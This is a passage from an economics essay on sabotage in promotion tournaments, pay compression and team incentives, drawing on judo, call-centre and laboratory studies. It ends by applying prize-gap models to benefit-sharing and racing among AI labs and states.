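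The rise in second and later penalties is harder to explain. A second shido used to turn the opponent's koka into a yuko, the next score up. After the change, it took the opponent from nothing to a yuko, a bigger step that should have made fighters more careful about a second offence. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that a fighter who uses his free offence early has more time left in the fight to commit others.

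Some of the increase could also reflect stricter refereeing of the same behaviour. A referee who knows that the first penalty has no consequences may give it sooner and for lesser offences, then feel bound to punish the next offence as well. Abolishing the koka removed the reward for a minor successful throw, which made honest attacks a little less worthwhile. And referees give some penalties for inactivity, which is closer to low effort than to sabotage. The direction of the result is convincing, but fighters' behaviour may have changed less than the doubling suggests.

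Judo fighters committed more offences against higher-ranked opponents, and lower-ranked fighters committed slightly more than higher-ranked ones. In *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants*, Deutscher, Frick and colleagues (2013) derive the same pattern from a model of football, in which favourites put in more productive effort and underdogs are more tempted to sabotage. In judo, a strong opponent attacks more, so a weaker fighter has more to obstruct. Fighters aren't choosing to sabotage the strongest of several rivals, because each has only one opponent.

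The judo result is in some ways more useful to an employer than the football one. If people sabotage more when the penalties are lighter, they will probably sabotage less when the penalties are heavier. But a referee watches every second of a judo fight, and few employers can watch their staff so closely.

### Helping and harming colleagues at work

Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey's 1998 survey of Australian employees was an early test in ordinary workplaces. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, it found that people tended to help each other less when their own pay depended on relative performance. Chowdhury and Gürtler count withheld help as sabotage, and they take this as evidence that sabotage matters outside the laboratory.

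The survey fits Lazear's theory, but workers competing for a large promotion also have more reason to work hard at their own jobs, so they may help less because they have less time, without wanting their colleagues to fail. The evidence for the theory would be stronger if these workers withheld help from their rivals but still gave it to colleagues in other departments. Firms with strong promotion contests may also attract less helpful people, and a survey taken at one time can't rule that out.

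In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016) assigned workers to pay schemes at random, which avoided the problem that different kinds of people choose different jobs. They hired 81 people in Chicago for one two-and-a-half-hour shift telephoning potential donors to a charity. The callers didn't know they were in an experiment.

Each caller received a list of 198 names. A third were "warm" contacts, who had given to the charity in the past three years, and the rest were "cold" contacts from the telephone directory. About 7 percent of calls to warm contacts produced a pledge, compared with 0.6 percent of calls to cold ones. The charity wanted new donors, so callers had to go through the list in order. Anyone a caller couldn't reach would go on the list of someone on a later shift, who was also a rival in the competitive schemes.

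A caller could therefore save time by skipping a cold contact and pretending to have called. If he marked the person as not at home, his rival would have to waste a call on the same number, which Flory and colleagues classed as sabotage. If he marked the number as wrong or the person as having refused, nobody would call again. They classed this as cheating, because it gave him an unfair advantage without hindering his rival. They later checked what the callers had recorded against the telephone records.

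The first group earned a flat $12 an hour. In the second, callers competed in pairs, and the one who raised more in pledges earned $16 an hour and the other $8. The third group also competed in pairs, but the winner earned $24 an hour and the loser $16. The next table shows the share of callers who did each thing at least once.

| | Flat pay, $12 | Rank pay, $8 or $16 | Rank pay, $16 or $24 |
|---|---|---|---|
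| Number of callers | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Skipped a cold contact and lied about it | 50% | 94% | 69% |
| Left the contact for a co-worker (sabotage) | 31% | 63% | 47% |
| Removed the contact from the list (cheating) | 31% | 69% | 50% |

The first two groups earned the same on average, so comparing them isolates the effect of the prize gap better than many laboratory studies do. The number of callers who committed sabotage doubled from five to ten. With so few people, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 13 if the pay scheme had no effect. The evidence that lying rose overall is much stronger.

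The callers probably didn't mean to harm anyone, though. A caller trying to beat his rival should have marked every skipped contact as not at home, since that saved him time and wasted the rival's. But callers were just as likely to remove skipped contacts, which only saved time. They could have done much more damage by striking out warm contacts they hadn't reached, which would have deprived their rivals of likely donors at almost no loss to themselves. They did this with only 0.6 percent of the warm contacts they hadn't dialled, and hardly more often under rank pay than under flat pay.

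Competition made people cut corners, sometimes at a colleague's expense, but almost nobody set out to destroy a colleague's chances. Flory and colleagues attribute this restraint to social norms and moral scruples. In Lazear's model, a bad conscience would count as a deterrent to sabotage. For serious sabotage, a prize of $20 for the evening was too small to outweigh that deterrent, but a promotion worth years of higher pay might be large enough.

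### Paying both contestants more

In Lazear's model, raising both prizes by the same amount has no effect on sabotage. The third group in the call centre had the same prize gap as the second, $8 an hour, but everyone earned $8 an hour more. The share of callers who lied fell from 94 to 69 percent. Sabotage and cheating each fell by about a quarter, though either fall could be due to chance. The share who wrote notes to help the next person to use the list rose from 62.5 to 87.5 percent, even though that person was a rival.

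The extra money was a surprise because it raised pay well above the advertised rate. Flory and colleagues think the callers responded to their employer's generosity by behaving better towards both the firm and their colleagues. In the laboratory, however, Harbring and Irlenbusch found that raising both prizes equally barely changed sabotage. Their players negotiated over many rounds with employers who could be generous or mean at any time, while the callers received one unexpected gift on their only shift. Regular employees would come to expect the higher pay, and their gratitude might wear off.

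If higher base pay does reduce sabotage, a firm could raise everyone's pay instead of narrowing the gap between winners and losers, though its wage bill would be larger. Tests of pay compression would also be harder to interpret, because raising the loser's pay both narrows the gap and makes the employer look generous, and sabotage could fall for either reason.

Most people would apparently rather not compete. Flory and colleagues let another 17 callers choose between the flat wage and competing for $8 or $16, and 16 of them chose the flat wage. Having to wait a few days for the bonus may have put some of them off.

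### Companies that rank their staff

There are many complaints about ranking at large companies but few tests of its effects. Besides Microsoft, Flory and colleagues mention Amazon, which had drawn heavy criticism for a culture in which employees regularly felt that co-workers were sabotaging them, but these accounts have no comparison group.

Even Microsoft's decision to drop its forced distribution would be hard to learn from, because the company began rewarding contributions to other people's success at the same time. If its engineers then cooperated more, either change could explain it. The mandate to limit top ratings for US federal employees could be more informative if agencies applied it at different dates and somebody measured how much colleagues helped each other before and after. Scarcer top ratings would make employees compete harder for each one, so in Lazear's theory help should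 decline first in the agencies that applied the limit first.

### The fairness explanation

Firms might also compress pay because large differences cause resentment, which is the explanation that Lazear doubted. Levine (1987) gave it a formal version in *Cohesiveness, Productivity, and Wage Dispersion*. His firm employs high-paid and low-paid workers, and its output is

q = C(w_L/w_H) × f(H, L),

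where f is what the two groups would produce from their numbers and skills alone, w_L and w_H are their wages, and C is cohesiveness, by which Levine means how far workers keep to the group's norms because they value its approval. C rises as the lower wage gets closer to the higher one. The firm therefore raises low wages above what it needs to recruit people, until a further raise would cost more than the additional output is worth.

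As an illustration, suppose a senior employee earns $100,000 and a junior one would accept $50,000. Their joint output is $200,000 multiplied by (junior wage ÷ senior wage)^0.4. If the junior earns $50,000, output is about $151,600 and profit after wages is about $1,600. Profit is highest when the junior earns about $69,000. Compared with paying $50,000, this adds about $19,000 to wages and nearly $21,000 to output.

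In this model, pay compression is profitable simply because low pay relative to colleagues weakens the norms that keep people working hard. The employees do not compete, since the junior has no chance of winning the senior's salary and neither gains by harming the other. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen developed a related explanation, in which people who consider their pay unfairly low respond by working less hard.

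Levine gathered evidence from many sources. Labour was more efficient and turnover lower in supermarkets where members of a work group had similar status. University administrators were more likely to leave if they earned little compared with others at the same university, even when their pay was good for their occupation. Workers owned about 18 plywood mills in the Pacific Northwest, which paid every worker-owner the same and were highly productive. Levine conceded that cause and effect could run the other way, because successful groups tend to earn more and to like their employer.

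He also recognised that cohesion could hurt a firm. If workers oppose the firm's goals, cohesion will make them better at restricting output, pilfering or bargaining for higher wages. Dye had a similar worry about workers colluding.

Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2016) produced much stronger evidence in *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*. In a month-long experiment with manufacturing workers in India, they randomly assigned production units to pay all members the same daily wage or different wages based on their initial productivity. They could then compare workers who earned the same wage, some in units where everyone earned that wage and others in units where pay differed.

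Unequal pay reduced output by 0.24 standard deviations. If output is roughly normally distributed, that would move a typical worker from the 50th percentile to about the 41st. Attendance fell by 12 percent, and both effects grew in later weeks. Workers in unequal units were also worse at cooperating when cooperation was in their own interest. But unequal pay had no discernible effect on output, attendance or group cohesion where workers could clearly see that some of them produced more than others.

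Sabotage for a prize can't easily explain these results. Breza and colleagues set the wages by past productivity, so a worker couldn't earn more by making a colleague do worse. The results seem to have depended on whether people could see a good reason for the pay differences.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Levine cited Lazear to support his own argument because both conclude that narrower pay differences can make people more cooperative. A firm with compressed pay and helpful employees is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other, although the two explanations make different predictions in other circumstances.

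| | Sabotage to win a prize | Resentment of unfair pay |
|---|---|---|
| Who behaves badly | People competing for the same prize | People who think they earn too little, whether or not they compete |
| What they do | Harm or refuse to help rivals | Work less, stay away, cooperate less with anyone |
| Effect of pay differences that are already settled | None | Harmful |
| Effect of measuring output more accurately | More sabotage at the same gap | Less resentment, if pay matches output |
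| Effect of raising both wages equally | None | Less resentment, if people compare wages as a ratio |

The fourth prediction is the most useful because the two explanations imply opposite results. Less noise leads to more sabotage in Lazear's model, whereas in the Indian experiment visible differences in productivity seem to have made unequal pay acceptable. Better measurement might also make saboteurs easier to catch, so a fair test would have to hold the chance of detection constant.

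The call-centre results are ambiguous on the last prediction. Raising the loser's pay from $8 to $16 and the winner's from $16 to $24 left the gap at $8 but raised the loser's pay from half of the winner's to two-thirds. The improvement in behaviour therefore fits Levine's model and gratitude for a surprise bonus equally well, but Lazear's model doesn't account for it.

An employer could distinguish between the explanations by randomly and independently varying how unequal current wages are and how much more the winner of the next promotion will earn. It would need to record who was competing with whom, what each person produced and whom each person helped. If a larger promotion prize made people withhold help from their rivals but not from others, that would be strong evidence for Lazear's explanation. If help and effort declined mainly where current wages were unequal, including among people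 with no promotion to compete for, fairness would be the better explanation, though both could apply in the same firm.

What a firm should do depends on whether its problem is resentment or sabotage. A firm troubled by resentment could keep large pay differences and show employees the output figures they are based on, but if the problem is sabotage, employees could use those figures to choose which rival to target.

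## Paying for shared or individual results instead of rank

Narrowing the prize gap weakens the motive for sabotage, but as long as any gap remains, a worker still gains when his rival does badly. Other pay schemes can remove that gain or even reverse it. For example, a worker who receives part of what his rival produces loses money when he damages the rival's work.

### A share in joint output

Take the two-worker illustration again, where effort costs μ²/2, sabotage costs kθ²/2 and g, the effect of a small lead on the chance of winning, is 0.5. Suppose the firm also pays each worker a fraction b of the pair's total output. One more unit of effort improves his chance of winning, as before, and now earns him b as well. One more unit of sabotage improves his chance just as much but costs him b, because it destroys output in which he has a share. The two conditions become

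gΔ + b = marginal cost of effort,
gΔ − b = marginal cost of sabotage.

He therefore supplies gΔ + b units of effort and (gΔ − b)/k units of sabotage, or no sabotage if gΔ is less than b. The next table uses k = 4, for which the best gap without a share was 1.2.

| Prize gap | Share of total output (b) | Effort | Sabotage | Surplus per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
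| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.360 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 |

A share of 0.2 raises effort by a third and cuts sabotage by a third. Compression would lower both.

With a share of 0.5 and a gap of 1, the workers do as well as they would if sabotage were impossible. A unit of a worker's own output earns him 0.5 through the prize and 0.5 through the share, which add up to its full value. A unit of his rival's output costs him 0.5 through the prize and earns him 0.5 through the share, so he has no reason to destroy it. He would have the same incentives if the firm paid him the full value of his own output, but here the firm needs to know only how much the pair produced together and who did better.

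The firm can also afford it. If each worker produces 1 unit by doing the basic job, as assumed earlier, total output is 4. Each worker's half is worth 2, and the loser gives 0.5 to the winner, so the winner receives 2.5 and the loser 1.5. The workers would also lose from the collusion that worried Dye. If both agreed to make no effort beyond the basic job, each would save 0.5 in effort but lose 1 in pay.

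If workers can help each other as well as sabotage each other, a share larger than gΔ gives them a reason to help. Suppose help costs as much as sabotage and the workers again split all the output. The best gap then falls from 1 to 0.6. Each worker puts in 0.8 units of effort and gives 0.05 units of help, and the surplus rises slightly, to 0.525.

### Why firms don't always do this

If a firm can measure each worker's output, it can pay for that output, and nobody gains by damaging a colleague's work. If it can't, adding a share of joint output to the prize helps only if the firm can measure that joint output, which is possible for a sales team but difficult for two vice-presidents who run the legal and personnel departments.

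The firm also has to know how much luck matters. If it assumes g is 0.5 but g is actually 0.75, a gap of 1 with a share of 0.5 leads to 1.25 units of effort, which is too much, and about 0.06 units of sabotage.

Each person's share shrinks as more people split the output. If ten people each receive a tenth and there is no prize, each supplies only 0.1 units of effort, because nine-tenths of what they produce goes to others. Sharing output protects colleagues' work only if the people who share it are roughly the same people who compete, so company-wide profit sharing does even less to deter sabotage between close rivals. In a firm of 1,000 people, each would receive at most 0.001 of every unit, so two of them competing for a promotion with a pay gap of 1.2 would still commit almost 0.15 units of sabotage each.

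Sharing output also exposes workers to the common shocks that a tournament cancels out. In the earlier example with a large common shock, half of the pair's joint output has a variance of 350, almost as high as the variance of 400 for a worker's own output. A worker who dislikes risk would want higher average pay for bearing it.

### Doing without the contest

Drago and Turnbull advise dropping the tournament when sabotage is a serious threat, but how well this works depends on what replaces it. In the illustration, a flat wage produces no effort beyond the basic job. Splitting output equally between two workers, with no prize, yields a surplus of 0.375 per worker. This beats the best contest without output sharing unless sabotage is more than about 10.6 times as hard as effort. But the surplus from equal sharing falls to 0.219 per worker among four people and 0.095 among ten, so the advice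 suits small groups better than large ones.

Drago, Garvey and Turnbull, in *A Collective Tournament*, propose a contest between workplaces. Colleagues then want each other to do well, and the prize gives them a reason to work hard. This produces the ideal result under what the paper calls "fairly restrictive conditions". It also makes the workplaces rivals, so it suits branches in different cities better than departments that depend on each other for information.

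### Promising equal pay

Team pay can lead to sabotage if the employer decides each person's pay too late. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2008) studies two workers on a project that either succeeds or fails. The employer can't tell how much each contributed, so she pays them only if the project succeeds. Each worker can make his teammate's job easier or harder with no extra effort. If the employer fixes the payments beforehand, both workers help as much as they can, since each wants the project to succeed.

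Often, though, the owner sets pay later, once she has seen who is good at the job. In one of their numerical examples, success is worth 4 and each worker has a cost parameter of 8, which his teammate can push up to 10. If both parameters stay at 8, the owner promises each worker 0.500 if the project succeeds, which it does 79 percent of the time, and each worker nets 0.347. If one worker pushes the other's parameter up to 10, relying on the saboteur becomes cheaper for the owner, so she raises his payment to 0.528 and cuts the other's to 0.472. The chance of success falls to 77 percent, but the saboteur nets 0.351. His teammate has the same reason to sabotage him, and when both do it, each nets only 0.322.

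The owner can prevent this by promising to pay both workers the same amount, whatever it turns out to be. A worker who increased his teammate's cost to 10 would then reduce his own net pay from 0.347 to 0.333, because the project would be less likely to succeed and he would get no raise. Both workers therefore help instead. The owner's profit is about 8 percent higher than under mutual sabotage, or about 26 percent higher if sabotage can double a worker's cost.

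Both workers still have a reason to work under equal pay here, because they earn more if the project succeeds, whereas in a tournament equal pay would remove that reason. A promise of equal pay is also easier to keep than a promise of a fixed salary. The owner can raise both payments if the labour market tightens, and Bose and colleagues point out that equal-pay laws in many countries help hold her to the promise.

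Equal pay may leave an able worker worse off. In another example, one worker is clearly better than the other, and neither can do the other much harm. Equal pay raises the owner's profit from 2.287 to 2.303 but cuts the better worker's net pay from 0.348 to 0.334. Promising equal pay can also hurt the owner if the two workers' contributions strongly reinforce each other. Each worker then needs the other to do well and will help without the promise, so equal pay only stops the owner from rewarding the better one.

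These results are more extreme than they would be in practice because they assume that sabotage takes no effort, so each worker does either as much harm or as much good as he can. Bose and colleagues suggest that where sabotage does take effort, allowing a small difference in pay might be better than strict equality, which would bring their advice close to Lazear's.

### Many winners and one loser

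A firm that keeps the contest can still change who gets sabotaged. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a 2003 paper by Yumoto in which everyone wins the same prize except the person who comes last. People then sabotage the weakest contestant to make sure somebody finishes below them.

In the earlier three-person example, a contestant had a 30 percent chance of beating his strong rival and a 60 percent chance of beating his weak one. He has to beat only one of them to avoid last place, and he has a 72 percent chance of doing so. Sabotage that adds five percentage points to his chance of beating the strong rival raises this to 74 percent, while adding five points against the weak rival raises it to 75.5 percent, because he is more likely to beat the weak rival.

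When a contest singles out one loser instead of one winner, able people have less reason to stay away, and in a contest with several rounds nobody has to fear taking an early lead. But the change mainly redirects sabotage toward people who are already struggling. If three contestants are equally able and luck is symmetric, the same prize gap creates the same incentive for effort and sabotage in both kinds of contest. If the firm dismisses the loser, it may be getting rid of the person his colleagues sabotaged rather than the one who was worst at the job.

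Fear of losing could also make a single bottom place a stronger motive than a single top one. Ryvkin and Wu (2024), in *The psychology of prizes*, model contestants who feel a loss more than an equal gain. These contestants work harder than people without this aversion if more than half of the group shares the top prize, and less hard if fewer than half win anything. With three contestants and a moderate aversion to loss (0.3 in their formula), a given prize gap motivates people 10 percent less if there is one winner and 10 percent more if there is one loser. Their model has no sabotage, but people who are keener to avoid last place should also be more willing to sabotage someone else to avoid it.

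### Evidence on mixed schemes

Danilov, Irlenbusch and Harbring (2019), in *Helping under a Combination of Team and Tournament Incentives*, came close to testing the formula for a share in joint output. They put 108 students in Cologne into teams of three. Each student chose how much effort to make and how much help to give. Help affected both teammates equally, and negative help counted as sabotage. The member with the highest output won a rank bonus of up to €12. In some teams, each member also earned a team bonus of 5 or 10 cents for every unit the team produced. The students decided only once, after more than an hour of practice in working out the consequences.

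The next table shows the average help each student gave, with predictions for self-interested players in parentheses.

| Rank bonus | No team bonus | Team bonus of 5 cents | Team bonus of 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 (0) | 6.0 (6) | 10.8 (12) |
| €3 | −3.8 (−3) | 3.7 (3) | 10.1 (9) |
| €6 | −5.0 (−6) | 1.5 (0) | 5.6 (6) |
| €9 | −6.0 (−9) | 0.6 (−3) | 1.6 (3) |
| €12 | −9.5 (−12) | 0.0 (−6) | 0.0 (0) |

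The rank bonus reduced help and the team bonus increased it, mostly by about as much as the theory predicts. When the rank bonus was €9 or €12, the theory predicted that students with the smaller team bonus would sabotage each other, but on average they didn't. The smaller team bonus also raised effort at every level of the rank bonus. Students with a team bonus earned more in total, so gratitude may explain part of the effect, but gratitude alone would be unlikely to match the predictions so closely.

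In these teams, the rank bonus raised effort but reduced help. Because each unit of help went to both teammates, the lost help outweighed the added effort. Calculated from the averages, output per student with the larger team bonus fell from about 39 units without a rank bonus to about 29 with the largest one.

Dutcher, Oexl and colleagues (2024), in *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams?*, reached a similar conclusion with 264 students in Innsbruck, who worked in teams of four for 24 rounds. Each member always received a quarter of the team's output. Some rounds added a rank bonus of 100 or 500 points, and a member's chance of winning it equalled their own output as a share of the team's. The researchers chose a model in which the bonus should leave total output unchanged, because the extra effort exactly makes up for the lost help.

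In teams of four able members, adding the smaller bonus reduced average output from 605 to 483. Effort rose only from 35.5 to 39.1, while the help each member gave each teammate halved, from 14.4 to 7.1. The larger bonus raised effort to 63.4 and brought output back up to 578, no better than with no bonus. Even then, students were reluctant to do outright harm. In teams of four less able members, they averaged 5.5 units of sabotage against each teammate at the larger bonus, compared with the 21.5 predicted by theory.

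Dutcher and colleagues varied the order of the two bonuses but always ran the rounds without a bonus first, so some of the fall in output might have happened anyway as cooperation faded. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that rank bonuses fail to raise output than that they reduce it.

The Cologne results support adding team pay to a contest, but neither experiment gives a firm that already has team pay much reason to add a contest. In the illustration, a prize improved on pure sharing because it offset free-riding, but the benefit was smaller once workers could help each other. A firm whose employees rely heavily on each other's help may do best with team pay alone.

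Evidence from ordinary workplaces is more limited. For *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, an early version of their study, Drago and Garvey (1993) asked Australian employees how often their colleagues refused to let others use their tools, equipment or machinery. Of the 723 people in the main analysis, 405 answered "never" and 63 "frequently" or "very frequently". Strong promotion incentives reduced help most in jobs with a wide range of tasks, and further checks suggested that competition was a better explanation than resentment of unequal pay. The survey is a poor test of profit sharing because it recorded who had a share in company results but not how large the share was.

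Drago and Garvey found that piece rates increased help among long-serving employees. They had expected a reduction, since time spent on a colleague's job is time away from one's own. They attribute the increase to repeated dealings, presumably because people who will work together for years can return favours. They also found that promotion incentives did less damage where supervisors kept track of who helped whom. In their model, helping doesn't affect the helper's rank if the supervisor gives him half the credit for what his help produced. Microsoft's later reviews likewise counted contributions to other people's success.

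### Fixed transfers and shares in a rival's output

A firm can give the loser more in two ways that affect behaviour differently. Suppose the prize gap is 1.2. If the firm moves a fixed 0.2 from the winner to the loser, the gap falls to 0.8, effort falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and sabotage falls from 0.15 to 0.10. If it instead leaves the prizes alone and pays each worker 0.2 of his rival's output, sabotage still falls to 0.10, but effort stays at 0.6.

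The fixed transfer leaves the loser better off, but its size doesn't depend on how much the winner produces, so neither worker has a reason to want the other to do well. A share of the rival's output gives each worker that reason. At a share of 0.6, a worker no longer gains from sabotage, even though the full prize of 1.2 is still at stake, and at a larger share he would gain by helping.

A payment stated as a percentage is a share in this sense only if sabotage can shrink it. A tenth of the winner's later profits is a share, because a contestant whose sabotage reduces those profits receives less. A tenth of a bonus the firm has already fixed is a fixed transfer. A promise to share the gains from AI could take either form. Even a true share deters only sabotage that reduces what the rival eventually produces. A contestant who can overtake a rival by delaying him briefly, without making his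 work less valuable, gives up almost nothing.

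## What the prize gap is in AI development

Benefit-sharing is a commitment by those who succeed with advanced AI to pass part of their gains to others. By Lazear's reasoning, it should make contestants less inclined to sabotage one another, but only as far as it narrows the prize gap. The contestants in AI development are AI companies, often called labs, and the states that host them or compete with them. The prize gap inside a firm is the difference between two salaries, but in AI development only part of the gap is money, and we can only guess its size.

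### Money, power and fear

The money part is the extra profit the leading developer earns. Power or security is what the lead gives the winner, such as the ability to set terms for other countries or safety from attack. Fear is the harm a contestant expects to suffer if a particular rival wins. Money and power mostly raise the winner's payoff, whereas fear lowers the loser's. An employee who misses a promotion rarely expects the winner to harm him, so Lazear's model can leave out fear.

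Some losers have little to fear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and pausing. One of its three outcomes is a "safe loss", in which one state loses to its rival but remains safe. A state that expects any loss to be safe would still miss out on money and power if it lost, but the fear part of its gap is zero. In the model, the costs of the race can also exceed the benefits of winning, which is rarely the case when people compete for a promotion.

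The mix probably differs between contestants. A company competing with another in the same country mainly wants money, while a state competing with a hostile state may care more about security. The parts also overlap, since money can buy power.

### What sharing half the money would do

Suppose two contestants each value winning over losing at 100, of which 60 is money, 20 is power or security, and 20 is fear. These numbers are invented, and other numbers would change the results.

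If the winner puts half the money into a pot that all contestants split equally, it ends up with 45 and the loser with 15. The money part of the gap falls from 60 to 30, and the whole gap from 100 to 70. The number of contestants doesn't affect the gap, because everyone draws the same amount from the pot.

Now suppose one contestant could attack the other's computers. The attack would cost 15, including the risk of retaliation, and raise the attacker's chance of winning by 0.2. At a gap of 100, that increase is worth 20, so the contestant gains by attacking. At a gap of 70, it is worth only 14, so the contestant does better not to attack.

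This assumes that everyone trusts the promise. If contestants think it has only an even chance of being kept, the expected gap is 85, halfway between 100 and 70. The attack is then worth 17, which is still more than it costs. It stops being worthwhile only if contestants put the chance above five in six. A promise they think has an even chance of being kept could still prevent attacks that cost between 17 and 20.

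A contestant must also intend to keep its own promise. If it secretly plans to keep all 60 when it wins, but trusts its rival to pay it 15 when it loses, its gap is 85 rather than 70. An enforceable promise therefore assures each contestant of payment if it loses and stops it from expecting to keep the whole prize if it wins.

The winner could also give half its money to someone else.

| Who receives half of the winner's money | Gap if the promise is certain | Gap if it has an even chance |
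|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the winner keeps it) | 100 | 100 |
| All contestants equally | 70 | 85 |
| Only outsiders | 70 | 85 |
| Only the losing contestant | 40 | 70 |

Giving the money to outsiders, such as the general public, narrows the gap as much as sharing it among the contestants. The loser gets nothing, but the winner keeps only 30. Paying only the loser leaves both contestants with 30, which removes the monetary part of the gap, and even a 50% chance of payment is enough to prevent the attack. This advantage shrinks as the number of losers grows. With three contestants, each loser gets 15 and the gap is 55, and with eleven, each gets 3 and the gap is 67.

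Sharing money can't remove the other two parts of the gap. If the contestants shared all the money equally, the gap would still be 40, and an attack that shifted the odds by 0.2 would still be worthwhile if it cost less than 8. If money made up only 20 of the original 100, sharing half of it would narrow the gap only to 90. Benefit-sharing is therefore more likely to reduce sabotage between two companies than between two hostile states.

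These calculations also treat the money as fixed. If an attack would reduce the rival's later earnings, a contestant with a percentage share of those earnings loses a little more by attacking, just as a worker paid from a colleague's output would lose by sabotaging that colleague.

### Nobody sets the prizes

A firm can narrow the gap by changing its pay scale. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that some contests, such as war, have no designer, and that in others the organiser doesn't control the prize. When companies lobby for a government licence, for example, the prize is the profit the licence brings. AI development resembles both cases. A government can tax or regulate companies in its territory, but no authority sets what one state gains by beating another.

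The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closest to a common set of rules in the United States. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026, committing to safety controls and audits. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast the companies develop AI, and concludes that each company still gains as much from speeding up as it did before the accord.

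Without a designer to set the prizes, contestants have to narrow the gap themselves, and one may promise to share before the other does. In that case, it matters a great deal who receives the money.

| Half the winner's money goes to | Gap for the contestant that promises | Gap for its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both contestants equally | 85 | 85 |
| Only outsiders | 70 | 100 |
| Only the loser | 70 | 70 |

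A company that promises money to the public if it wins has less to gain from attacking its rival. The rival has as much to gain from attacking as before, because it still gets nothing if it loses and keeps everything if it wins. A one-sided promise protects the company that makes it only if the company would also pay the rival.

Such a promise is also expensive. Without it, both contestants attack, the odds stay even, and each wastes 15. If one promises half its money to the other, neither attacks, and the contestant that made the promise saves 15. But it also has an even chance of paying 30, an average cost of 15. It comes out ahead only if the rival's attack would have done other damage.

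A mutual promise is easier to accept. If two evenly matched contestants agree to share half the money equally, neither gives up anything on average, and each saves the 15 it would have spent on attacking. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning gives up 9 on average, which is still less than it saves. However, both contestants must trust each other, and a leader who is already safe from attack gains nothing from the agreement.

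### Attacks meant to stop a rival

When one of two contestants must win a race, stopping the rival is the same as winning, so fear of the rival winning counts as part of the prize gap. Stopping the rival differs from winning when the attacker has no chance of winning, or when the attack keeps anyone from winning the prize for years. An attack meant only to prevent a feared outcome isn't meant to improve the attacker's rank, so it falls outside the usual definition of sabotage, though it may do the same damage. A useful name for it is preventive sabotage.

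*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how attacks, or the threat of them, can stop a leading developer from rushing ahead. This makes it harder to gain a big advantage in capability, even if the attacker doesn't overtake anyone.

A state with no prospect of building advanced AI might be 100 worse off if a hostile rival succeeded. An attack that lowers the rival's chance of success by 0.2 is then worth 20 to the state, so it attacks if doing so costs 15. It still attacks if the rival promises half its money to other countries but none to this state. If the rival instead promises the state 30, and nobody else would succeed in the rival's place, the attack also forfeits an expected 6. That reduces the attack's value to 14, which is less than it costs, so the state holds back. Narrowing the gap between winner and loser therefore deters this state only if it raises what the state itself receives.

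But a state that fears conquest has little reason to believe that the conqueror will keep paying it, and the greater its fear, the harder the promise is to believe. Reducing the fear directly may work better. In the original example, the half-believed promise left a gap of 85. If each contestant could also assure the other that losing would be safe, the gap would fall to 65 and the attack would no longer be worthwhile.

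A contestant may instead fear an accident that destroys everyone, whoever causes it. This fear weakens the motive to win, since there may be no prize to enjoy. If every outcome carries a 50% chance of catastrophe, a gap of 100 is worth only 50 in expectation, and the attack is worth 10. But if the attack would make catastrophe less likely, the contestant has a separate reason to attack. Benefit-sharing could strengthen that reason, because a contestant with a guaranteed share has more to lose from a rival's recklessness.

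Fear can also change which rival a contestant attacks. In promotion contests, the usual target is the strongest rival, but a state with two rivals might attack a weaker enemy and leave a stronger ally alone because it fears the enemy more.

Better security works against both kinds of attack. If an attack cost more than 20, it wouldn't be worthwhile in any of these examples, with or without sharing. *Against racing to AGI* considers it possible that developers, with AI's help, will improve their cybersecurity enough to prevent attacks reliably, though attackers may improve too. The balance between attack and defense matters most between powerful states, because their resources are similar.

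### When less effort is a gain

When an employer compresses pay, it loses some of the effort it wants from its staff. In AI development, effort largely means working faster on more capable systems. If speed is dangerous, reducing that effort may be one of the main benefits of a narrower prize gap.

Gan's model quantifies this by following three labs from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Computing power doubles every six months, and more capable AI speeds up the research. The labs also learn about safety over time, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to control it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

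If the labs avoid catastrophe, one of them wins a commercial prize worth three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. A year's lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5, but doesn't guarantee the prize.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
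| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

"No contest" means a lottery decides who gets the prize, so speed no longer helps. In the last row, all three labs adopt the research share that maximises their joint payoff.

An extra month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, meaning the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A racing lab accepts the month only if it lowers that total by at least

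Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the share of the industry's total value that depends on winning. With κ at 7.5 percent and π at 0.5, the threshold is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a rule common to all labs, a month of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the hazard by at least 0.25 percent. Racing labs require a much larger reduction because each counts only a third of the danger it creates and because delay gives its rivals an advantage.

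### Pooling half the prize in Gan's model

Under Gan's formula, sharing the prize would lower π, though he doesn't discuss sharing. Suppose three labs each keep 1 whatever happens and the winner also gets a prize of 3, so the winner has 4 and the others have 1 each. If the winner puts half the prize into a pot that all three split equally, it ends up with 3 and the others with 1.5 each. The total is still 6, but the part that depends on winning falls from 3 to 1.5, so π falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

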